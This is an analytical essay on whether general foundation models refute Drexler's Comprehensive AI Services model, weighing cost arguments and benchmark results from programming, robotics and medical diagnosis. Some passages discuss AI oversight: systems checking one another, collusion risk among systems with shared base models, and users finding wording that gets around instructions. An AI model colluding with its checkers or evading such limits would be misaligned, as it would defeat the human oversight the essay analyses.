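# Do General Foundation Models Refute Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services?

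## What Drexler's 2019 report claimed

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of what form very capable artificial intelligence might take and how it might develop. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence would belong to a collection of AI systems, each providing limited services, and that no single system would have to be general. Since then, most AI has come to be built on foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks through further training, instructions or tools. The same model may translate a letter, debug a program and explain a reaction in organic chemistry. This looks like the opposite of what Drexler expected, and critics have asked whether it refutes him.

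General models count heavily against Drexler's expectation that broad capability would come from many narrow systems, but much less against his expectation that people would build and use AI as a set of services. His remaining claim, that nobody needs a single all-purpose agent, is still disputed.

Drexler writes that AI services are typically optimised to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does this for some task. A common example is a translation program, which translates a sentence and then stops. A service's client may be a person or another program. Drexler contrasts services with what he calls the AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, which this report calls the unified agent: a single general system that plans and acts over long periods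 towards its own or assigned goals. The version he argues against also modifies itself to become more intelligent. Much of the writing on AI risk at the time, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), focused on such an agent, and Drexler wrote largely in reply to that work.

### How a collection becomes general

Drexler begins with the research and development that produces AI systems. This work breaks down into tasks such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, none of which requires a system that can do everything. He then argues that if advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, because those are human tasks too. By 2017 researchers had already used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to discover new network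 designs and training rules. People still had to define what the software searched through, and Drexler expected such dependence on human insight to last for some time.

Automated research is a further set of services that produce new services. Some interpret a client's request, while others suggest an implementation, build it, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Better components then speed up the research that produces the next ones. Drexler describes this recursive improvement as spread across a field of loosely connected activities, whereas many writers had pictured a machine rewriting itself. The finished product can be fixed software that learns nothing while it works. Drexler emphasizes that learning and competence are separable, pointing out that an expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems.

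The collection of services is general because it can produce a new service when none exists for a task. Drexler said in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI.

Drexler pictures a space of tasks covered with tiles, where similar tasks lie close together. Each tile is a service and covers the tasks that service can perform, so broader services are larger tiles. A gap between tiles is a task that no service yet handles. Behind the gaps is a second layer of tiles for metalearning systems, which learn how to learn and can train a new service on demand. These tiles are broad but slow, because their first use requires data and computing power. Behind them is a layer of systems for AI research, which are broader still and require more resources.

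He also suggests how software might find the right service for a task. Deep-learning systems commonly represent things as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that similar things get similar vectors. A developer could train vectors for tasks and services together, then measure how well a task *q* matches a service *k* by, for instance, their cosine similarity, *q·k* / (|*q*||*k*|), which is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. The lookup is practical at scale, since an algorithm of the time could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and Alibaba used it to recommend products. Drexler adds that the picture would hold even if some other matching technique turned out better.

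Drexler's argument from automated research applies whether the collection contains ten million small systems or a dozen enormous ones. He based his expectations about system size on separate arguments.

### Three claims

Drexler does not number his claims, and in the report they support one another. But they are logically distinct, so evidence against one may not refute the others.

Drexler's specialisation claim is that broad capability will come from many relatively narrow systems, each trained differently. He writes that generality is "a challenge, not a default", and he expects diminishing returns from extending one system's ability to generalise across all human knowledge. He finds it hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system could mean on that scale. He also observes that the networks for recognising faces, classifying images, playing Go and translating languages were all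 different, and says it would be surprising if one architecture proved best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English to French.

One of his reasons was that organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so separate learners can master them in parallel, as people do. Another was that, in machine learning at the time, training on one task gave limited help with another, even among similar video games. In the 2018 talk, Drexler also doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, asking what single reward would teach organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots.

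Drexler cites a translation system built by Google researchers, in which a managing component sent fragments of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. These "experts" came to specialise during training, without anyone assigning their specialties. Drexler takes this as evidence that division of labour is natural in AI. It is, but it also shows that labour can be divided inside one model that learns as a whole, which is very different from a market of separately developed systems.

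Drexler's strongest wording comes in his discussion of optimisation. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, he writes, an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". Skills outside the task use resources, so a developer who optimises for efficiency will remove them. He later writes that competencies far from a system's task will be "reliably absent". These claims are the most open to challenge in the report, but they apply only when the developer optimises for one bounded task and penalises the system for resources used on anything else. A developer who wants a thousand tasks from the same system has no reason to remove the extra skills, and the argument does not cover that case.

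The services claim is that people will develop and use AI mainly as bounded, task-focused services. Drexler says this is already true, since AI deployment "is dominated by AI services" such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. He extends the claim to the future by arguing that almost every practical task either has natural limits on its scope and duration or allows developers to set them. These tasks include developing AI systems, running them and checking how well they run. The claim describes what a system does for a client and does not specify how the system works inside. Drexler takes this separation of function from implementation from software engineering, where programmers can replace the code behind an interface without affecting its users.

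Drexler's claim would be empty if any useful behaviour counted as a service, because no discovery about AI could then count against it. But services have bounds and clients. A system left running indefinitely in pursuit of an open-ended goal has no such bounds, so it isn't a service, and Drexler says that a system acting for no outside client is better described in terms of goals than of services.

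The agency claim is that superintelligent capability does not require unified agents, and that such agents offer little extra value. The twelfth section of Drexler's report is headed "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He responds to two arguments that such agents are inevitable. The first is that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably produce them. Drexler replies that automated research yields recursive improvement without a self-improving agent. The second is that the agents would be too useful for anyone to resist building. He replies that an AI system's value lies in what it does for people, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every competence. Meeting a general demand for services requires a way to add competences, which the service of developing services provides.

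Drexler argues that an agent adds nothing that the collection of services lacks, and that combining research, planning and action in one opaque system hides their complexity without reducing it. With separate components, developers can test each part, compare rival proposals and use one system to criticise another.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in AGI, and his comprehensive services include building agents, even dangerous ones, so no agent could do something the services could not. The substantive question is whether separately developed parts, suitably coordinated, can match a single integrated system on cost and performance. Drexler thinks they can, but Shah expected a unified agent to outperform CAIS at most tasks once someone could build one.

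The agency claim is also compatible with the existence of agents. Drexler counts self-driving cars, which plan and act, among the useful products of AI development. He thinks somebody will probably build unified agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

Either claim can be true without the other. One general model could serve thousands of clients in short, limited jobs, in which case the specialisation claim would fail but the services claim would hold. A single agent with long-term goals might also be assembled from many narrow parts, so specialisation would be real but would not protect against agency.

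### Narrow tasks and broad knowledge

Drexler holds that an AI system can have broad knowledge while performing a narrow task. His favourite example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned text in one language into text in another. Doing this superbly, however, requires knowledge with no obvious limit. A translator of chemistry books needs to know chemistry, and a translator of novels needs some grasp of human motives. Drexler would welcome a translation system that also knew philosophy, geophysics and engineering, and he holds that such a system could be superintelligent without being an agent in any ordinary sense.

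He supports this with results from Google's translation research. One network learned to translate twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), no more than a model for a single pair used, and its performance came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. It represented sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever language they were in. This was a general model on a small scale, since it did with one set of parameters what had previously taken a dozen. But all twelve tasks were translation, so the result is little evidence about whether one network could also play Go.

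Drexler also expects the architecture of complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", and describes his components as differentiated but not necessarily narrow. Modules for chemistry, history and mathematics would train on overlapping material, and developers would draw soft boundaries between them for efficiency. His account therefore allows from the start for services that cover large areas of the task space. He remarks that a search for services close to a new task could find trained networks as candidates for fine-tuning, that is, for further training on the new task. This is an early form of the idea of adaptation, but it takes up only part of one sentence in a discussion of lookup methods, and Drexler does not suggest that a handful of networks might become the starting point for nearly everything.

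These passages are in some tension with the ones about optimisation. The ideal translation system contains a great deal of engineering knowledge, yet according to Drexler a translation system will never plan a route. Both claims can be true only if a network can hold knowledge of a subject without acquiring much skill at using it for other purposes. Drexler relies on that assumption but does not defend it at length.

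### Forecast and advice

Drexler says in his fourth section that the report both describes and recommends. The services model describes how people already develop AI, and he expects the pattern to extend to superintelligent capability. He advises developers to keep to it because it makes checks and competition between systems easier. He considers it fortunate that the description and the advice agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when these fit the direction the field is already taking. Shah, in the discussion under his summary, took the model to be mostly descriptive.

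The report mixes forecast with advice, which makes it harder to refute. If developers abandon services for unified agents, the forecast fails, but the advice may be as good as before or more urgent. Drexler also hedges the forecast. He writes several times that something "will (or readily could)" happen, and only "will" makes a prediction that events can contradict.

Drexler wrote the report as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, and the institute published it in January 2019. The following month, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt several tasks without separate training for each. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) notes in Drexler's defence that fine-tuning of language models had become popular only months earlier. Drexler's description of separate networks for faces, Go and translation was accurate for the field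 at the time.

"Narrow, task-specific AI" is therefore only a partly fair summary. "Task-specific" fits well if it refers to the jobs that systems do. "Narrow" fits the skills Drexler expected most systems to have, and he conceded in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems behind specialised services. But it does not fit the knowledge he expected them to have, and it ignores the large tiles. Barnett took away a stronger claim, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended it. The remark about fine-tuning shows that Drexler did not intend quite that, but a reader who took the race car and the bus as his central point could understandably have thought he did.

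## The objection: one trained model can serve almost every task

Barnett's objection in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is mainly about cost. If developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, they bear the full cost of training each time. This was tolerable in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny, but it is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes 10^25 arithmetic operations, the figure Barnett used in 2023. With a foundation model, a developer does most of the training once, and each adaptation takes comparatively little computation.

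Barnett offers this as an update to Drexler's model, whose core he thinks may well be right. He allows that Drexler may never have meant that systems would be trained separately. Even so, the cost argument counts against the specialisation claim, because it gives developers a strong reason to avoid training many separate systems.

### The price of a hundred tasks

Suppose developers want to automate N tasks. If each task costs C to automate separately, the total is N × C. If a shared model costs F to train and c to adapt to each task, the total is F + N × c. The shared model is cheaper once N is greater than F / (C − c).

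In Barnett's example, C is $1 trillion, F is $999 billion and c is $1 billion. For a single task, both methods cost $1 trillion. For 100 tasks, separate training costs $100 trillion, while the shared model and its 100 adaptations cost $1.099 trillion. The figures are invented, and they favor the shared model by assuming that general training costs no more than narrow training. The argument does not need that assumption, because a shared model that cost $10 trillion to train would still be cheaper overall for 11 or more tasks.

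Barnett also expects automation to arrive in one big "lump", and notes that the economist Robin Hanson had predicted the opposite. With separate training, companies automate the most profitable tasks first, and the others wait until economic growth makes them affordable. With a shared model, companies can automate almost nothing until somebody has paid the $999 billion fixed cost, but soon afterwards they can automate almost anything. No single task has to justify that cost. Nobody would spend $1 trillion to automate a task worth $20 billion, but a hundred such tasks are together worth $2 trillion, more than the $1.099 trillion it would cost to automate them all.

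The argument that generality comes in one lump is weaker than the argument that sharing a model saves money. It assumes that a single fixed cost, F, buys complete generality, but Barnett points out that generality has grown by degrees. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3. If this continues, each generation will have its own fixed cost and be able to do another batch of tasks. The generations could still follow each other quickly. Barnett guessed that a model able to automate almost everything people do would need between 100,000 and ten billion times the training compute of one just general enough for a few valuable tasks, and he expected a fast transition if the lower figure was right. One commenter objected that progress would shoot up once AI began to speed up AI research. Barnett agreed that compute and algorithms might then improve faster, but he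 still expected generality to rise smoothly with each increase in compute. That rise could still be very sudden in calendar time.

The lump also depends on c being small for every task. Drafting a contract may take no more adaptation than a paragraph of instructions, whereas robotic surgery would require special equipment and long trials. Suppose adapting the model costs $1 billion for each of fifty tasks and $500 billion for each of the other fifty. The total is about $26 trillion, still roughly a quarter of the cost of separate training. But nearly all of that money pays for adaptation to individual tasks, and companies would probably automate the expensive half one task at a time, much as in the gradual picture that Barnett rejected.

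### Copies of one worker, or many kinds of work

Drexler knew that developers could share the cost of training. In the sixteenth section of his report, he considers N agents, perhaps thousands or millions, that pool what they learn. Together they gain experience N times as fast as one agent, and the training cost per agent falls to 1/N of the total. His example is the self-driving car. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and a car that learned only from its own journeys could not have competed with one that learned from the whole fleet.

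However, N in this calculation is the number of copies, while in Barnett's it is the number of different tasks. Drexler recommends pooled learning for agents that "share similar tasks". A million cars can divide the cost of learning to drive, but a translation service would still need its own training. Drexler also expected developers to reuse the same basic algorithms for many purposes, training them each time on different data. He thus foresaw that services would share designs and code, but not that they would share the trained network itself, which is the source of Barnett's saving.

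When Drexler was writing, training on one task did little to help with another, so he found it "implausible" that reinforcement learning on a single system was the best way to develop both witty conversation and skilful driving. Yet one of his own examples suggests that driving could benefit from knowledge learned elsewhere. Children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely across roads, so a system that learns only from roads may fail to anticipate it. Drexler concluded that a driving system should draw on a separate component with a good model of human behaviour.

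Broad training offers another solution, because one model can learn about roads and playgrounds together. Language foundation models do this mainly by learning to predict the next piece of text, an objective that works equally well on a chemistry textbook and a Greek grammar. This largely answers the question Drexler raised in his 2018 talk about what one reward could teach such different subjects. His third example, controlling tennis-playing robots, is harder to learn from text.

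### Few developers and common ancestors

If training the shared model is expensive enough, only a few companies can afford it. Barnett expects the whole AI economy to depend on those few, and thinks a company even two orders of magnitude behind the leader would have practically no customers.

CAIS never required many developers, although some readers imagined a busy market. Drexler argues in section 34 that automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation. He writes that one organisation might pull far ahead of its competitors if progress came to depend on rapidly improving proprietary tools. The structure of research tasks need not change much, he adds, because the way work divides into tasks is only loosely connected to the number of organisations. A commenter on Barnett's essay recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services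 on one floor of the DeepMind building. Barnett accepted that CAIS allows for concentration and replied that foundation models make it nearly certain, which adds a prediction to CAIS without contradicting it.

His other consequence is more awkward for Drexler. If most important AI systems are modified versions of a few base models, a flaw in one base model may reappear in thousands of products. Drexler's safety proposals rely on systems checking one another, and he lists similarity among systems, including shared histories, as a condition that makes collusion easier. A shared base model weakens these checks even without collusion. If three checkers each miss a tenth of all errors, together they miss one error in a thousand when their failures are independent, but still a tenth when they all miss the same errors.

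Developers can reduce this problem by using a competitor's model as the checker, but models from different companies may be less independent than they look. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a programming model, based on one of Nvidia's, on 1.2 million worked solutions produced by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The two models have different base networks, but the Nvidia-based model learned a good deal from DeepSeek's, possibly including some of its mistakes. Barnett suggests that the small number of developers loosely cancels out the danger, because they should be easier to control. That is a guess, and it depends on someone actually controlling them.

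### General models against specialised ones

The cost argument is decisive only if an adapted general model performs about as well as a system built for the task. In 2021 this was far from obvious. Researchers at Stanford had just coined the term "foundation model". Marcus and Davis replied in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that many of AI's prominent successes had come from techniques highly specialised for one task. They cited AlphaGo, the poker program Libratus and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and saw no reason to think foundation models could replicate these achievements on their own. They also doubted that such models could easily convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, which requires looking up an exchange rate and multiplying. Developers got round the conversion problem by giving models tools.

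Contest programming is a better test of the larger point, because the problems are hard and a computer can mark the answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1, a general reasoning model, with o1-ioi, a version specialised for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training on programming and a hand-designed procedure for the contest. The procedure split each problem into its subtasks, generated 10,000 programs for each, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and selected up to 50 to submit. The comparison also includes o3, a later general model with no such hand-designed procedure.

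On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 reached a rating of 1673, o1-ioi reached 2214 and o3 reached 2724. At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check its programs, often by writing a slower, simpler version and comparing the results.

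Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, but o3, a newer general model, then overtook the specialised system by almost as much again. This shows how quickly a specialised system can lose its lead when the underlying general models are improving. It doesn't show that general training is the more efficient way to produce a contest programmer, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning and, for the olympiad problems, more recent training data.

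More recently, Ficek and colleagues compared two general Nvidia models of very different sizes after training each further on contest problems. The small one received much more of this training. The scores below are each model's average share of points on the 2025 olympiad with single attempts.

| Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion parameters | General | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, 30 billion parameters | Specialised for contests | 48.5% |
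| Nemotron-3-Ultra, 550 billion parameters | General | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, 550 billion parameters | Specialised for contests | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General, used as the teacher | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |

Extra training allowed the small model to beat a general model eighteen times its size. That would be valuable to anyone who needs many contest solutions at low cost, and it is the sort of efficiency that Drexler had in mind. But the best general model and the specialised models' own teacher model, also a general one, both beat the two specialised models. With GLM-5.2 as the teacher instead, the large specialised model's score rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's.

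A specialised system did, however, outscore every human contestant at the 2026 olympiad, which no AI system had done before. A version of the large contest model scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. It ran during the contest, under the same limits on time and submissions, and used up to 760 graphics processors to write and select programs. The contest-specific adjustments may have mattered little, since the same family of model averaged 521.72 in five later runs with the researchers' standard procedure. The researchers did not test a general model with this procedure on the 2026 problems, so it is unclear how much the specialised training contributed. In any case, the specialised system began as a foundation model and learned from another one.

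Robot control is a harder test, and closer to Drexler's tennis player. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave general models a simulated robot arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model completed 5.5% of its attempts when it controlled the arm directly. The models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a neural network trained to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements, but on the standard set of 40 tasks they all did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, often overrode movements that would have succeeded. The general models were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, where the strongest of them sometimes succeeded.

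By autumn the general models had improved, but purpose-built systems still handled objects better. In October 2026, four general models took part in RoboColiseum, a simulated test of robot control. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that they easily beat purpose-built systems at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than Paimon, a purpose-built system, at complex manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands, so in Barnett's terms c for that task was one sentence.

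Newer models appeared within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The test therefore allows very little adaptation. The robot is also hard to control, and in July none of the models that Berman and colleagues tested could get a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor.

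Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), also from November, combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. Language models hold the first two places, ahead of every architecture designed specifically for robot control. Playground adds that robots are still slow, that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved and that the most capable systems cost the most to use. An overall ranking can hide particular strengths, so the index does not show that Paimon has lost its lead in manipulation. But language models now compete with purpose-built systems in much more of robotics than they did in the summer.

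These results count heavily against the specialisation claim as a forecast. Drexler expected broad capability to come from many systems with different training, but the broadest capability now comes from single models that write programs, follow conversations and control robots. Specialisation still helps when a small model must do one job at low cost, or when a job depends on skilled physical movement. The claim could recover only if adapting a general model remained nearly as expensive as training a separate one across a large share of the economy. Robotics looked like the most likely area for this, but the cost of adaptation there appears to be falling.

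## The reply: services can be built on a general model

Drexler accepted much of the objection. In July 2023 he added comments to 28 of the 40 sections of his report. He wrote that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated", but he thought his abstract account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted quite well.

His clearest concession was about specialisation. He had imagined "specialized systems providing specialized services", but one general technology could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. In section 13, he had also argued that a single general system hides complexity without reducing it. He accepted that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" by showing how broad ability could fit into one system.

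Drexler doesn't say which part of his argument survives, but the best candidate is that general systems are hard to inspect. Training spares developers the work of designing each skill and joining it to the others, so a general system is much easier to build than he had supposed. But anyone who wants to know why it recommended a particular plan still has to sort through everything inside it.

In other comments, Drexler treats foundation models as an extension of his own ideas. His report had cited self-driving cars as evidence of the value of pooled experience, and he now describes fine-tuned foundation models as "an even broader form of aggregated learning". He is less convincing on section 9 of the report, which holds that people can often work out roughly what an opaque system knows and can do. He comments that current uses of language models fit this claim. But a general model used for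 translation still has all its other skills to worry about, most of which a network trained only to translate would lack.

He answers the objection in one sentence: "Generality facilitates specialization." A broadly trained model is a good base for focused services because it needs so little further work. If he is right, the services claim can be true even if the specialisation claim is false.

### From one model to many services

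Developers have several ways to turn a general model into a service, and they often combine them. Fine-tuning produces a copy of the network with altered parameters. Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and place instructions before every request, for example telling the model to check insurance claims and refuse anything else. The same network can then check claims for one client while it tutors a student for another.

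Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search engine or a booking system. They extend what a service can do, and withholding them limits it. A claims checker without access to the payment system, for example, cannot pay a claim. A developer can also start every job with no record of earlier ones, because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the surrounding software saves some text and supplies it again.

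*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition of an AI agent that covers most of these options. It defines an agent as a tuple (Φ, A, M, π). Φ is the reasoning component (usually a language model), A is the set of tool calls available to the agent, and M is its memory. The function π chooses the next action based on the actions and results so far. Two services can share the same Φ and differ in A and M, whereas Drexler expected in 2019 that they would have different Φs.

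A service built on a general model has weaker limits than the services Drexler described earlier, when he expected training to remove skills outside the task. The general model keeps those skills, so the limits lie in the software around it. Instructions are the least reliable of these limits because users sometimes find wording that gets around them. Drexler himself calls the task focus of language models "flawed, but bounded".

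Running costs bring back some of the specialisation that shared training removed, as Barnett himself pointed out. A large model generally costs more to run than a small one. Suppose a job costs g on the general model and s on a small specialised version, which costs D to create. The small version becomes cheaper after D / (g − s) jobs. If D is $100,000, g is 2 cents and s is 0.2 cents, the break-even point is about 5.6 million jobs. A large bank sorting its customers' messages could reach that number quickly, but a clinic for a rare disease never would. If the general model's price then fell to 0.4 cents, the break-even point would rise to 50 million jobs.

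Specialising after general training is therefore most useful for routine, high-volume work. The resulting models can be quite narrow, but they are derived from a general model and often trained using one as well. This supports the services claim but provides little support for the specialisation claim.

### An agency architecture, step by step

Some jobs are too large for one service. In 2019 Drexler pictured software looking up the right service for each task, but by 2023 he thought that stable patterns of delegation were closer to what developers were doing. In February 2023 he described one such pattern in *The Open Agency Model*, and he now calls it an agency architecture. In this pattern, an organisation of AI systems and people has separate roles for planning, criticism, choice, execution and review. He intends it for projects that need many skills over a long period, such as building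 a factory or developing a drug. He thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car or playing a board game.

Suppose a company wants to build a factory. It gives several generative models the same brief, including a budget and a deadline, and they produce competing plans. Other models criticise the plans, perhaps by checking the cost estimates or looking for safety problems. People read these criticisms, choose a plan and discard most of the others. The chosen plan is divided into tasks with limited authority, time and money. For example, one service can order steel up to a fixed sum and do nothing else. Separate monitors compare the results with the plan. If construction falls behind, the planning models propose changes and people choose again, sometimes revising the goal.

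In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler argues that human institutions already work like this. Spacecraft have reached the Moon although no single person understood the whole project. He writes that the pattern "scales freely" to superintelligent capability in every role, but the comparison with institutions cannot establish that. A board of directors can usually judge a plan from people about as capable as its members, but it would find a plan from a far more capable planner harder to judge and would depend heavily on its AI critics.

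Drexler says that the architecture describes roles and leaves open which systems fill them. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and large general models could fill any or all of the roles. This separates the services claim from the specialisation claim more clearly than anything in the 2019 report. But it also makes the choice of critics important, because Drexler wants them to be diverse and independent, and a company that uses one base model for both planning and criticism may end up with critics that are neither diverse nor independent.

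The 2026 essay also states that compound AI systems, meaning systems with several components, "have become dominant". The evidence for this is thin. A footnote quotes a February 2024 post from Berkeley AI Research, which makes the weaker claim that compound systems "increasingly" produce the best results. The post was also almost two years old when the essay appeared. The term "compound" is very broad, since one model with a search engine already has two components. Many commercial products are compound in this sense but don't have separate planners and critics.

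### One model in five roles

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good test of the reply because its developers ran the same models with and without assigned roles. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with a few sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when the diagnostician specifically asks for it. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of tests and visits.

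In the baseline condition, the model receives a few lines of instructions. In MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to tests that are poor value.
- Dr. Checklist looks for invalid test names and inconsistencies.

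The panel debates and then agrees on the next step. These are the results with o3, the general OpenAI model that had overtaken the specialised contest programmer:

| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Average medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in five roles, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 in five roles | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels, with another to pick the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

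Assigning roles cut the medical cost by 40%. It also raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Running several panels did raise accuracy significantly. Weaker models gained more from the roles, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled early on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered toxins within the hospital from the first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

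The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the roles a little. The baseline instructions did not mention cost, so some of the saving may come simply from telling the model to economise. Running o3 cost only about 15 cents per case, so cost, the usual reason for replacing a general model with a smaller one, hardly matters here.

In newer results that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, against 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that it scored 80% on a separate set of emergency cases, and that the simulation did not establish an effect on patients' health. MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement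 came from stronger base models, and Microsoft's arrangement of roles added to it. The physician Yusuf Yeşil comes to a similar conclusion in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026).

MAI-DxO fits the services claim well, since each consultation is a limited job that ends with a diagnosis. It doesn't support the specialisation claim, because the same general model plays all five specialists. It supports the agency claim only modestly. The roles made a strong model much more economical but not much more accurate, and Dr. Challenger may share Dr. Hypothesis's blind spots because both are the same model.

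### When dividing the work helps

Diagnosis may suit a panel unusually well. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks the work, while the members of a decentralised team debate. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total amount of computation, so each member of a team could use less of it than an agent working alone.

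The table gives the single agents' average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
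| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. Centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the *Minecraft* tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between agents used up computation that the team needed for reasoning.

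Across all six benchmarks, these large differences average out to a −0.3% effect from using a team. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to reduce performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task's problems. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in performance. The model did predict the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

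*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents built web applications, the amount of text processed per agent fell until a team had about eight agents, then rose as more were added. These figures don't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

The study by Kim and colleagues offers some support for Drexler's emphasis on review. They estimated from the agents' logs that coordination failures created far more extra work in independent teams (a factor of 17.2 relative to a single agent) than in centralised ones (a factor of 4.4). The effect on final results was much smaller, with the teams' error rates typically 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

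A single agent in this study is one language model working on a limited task, not a unified agent that pursues goals over long periods, so its wins don't affect the services claim. They do matter for the agency claim, because Drexler thinks well-coordinated parts can match an integrated system on cost and performance. The parts failed to do so when the steps were closely linked and the budget was fixed. He could reasonably reply that he designed the architecture for factories rather than *Minecraft* walls, and that a company spending billions would gladly pay extra for independent review. But this defends the architecture more as a safeguard than as a way to get better performance.

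Better models may weaken the performance argument further. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier, and with each improvement there are more tasks on which a team no longer helps. But people also give better models harder tasks, and some of those will divide as neatly as financial analysis does.

### What could count against the model

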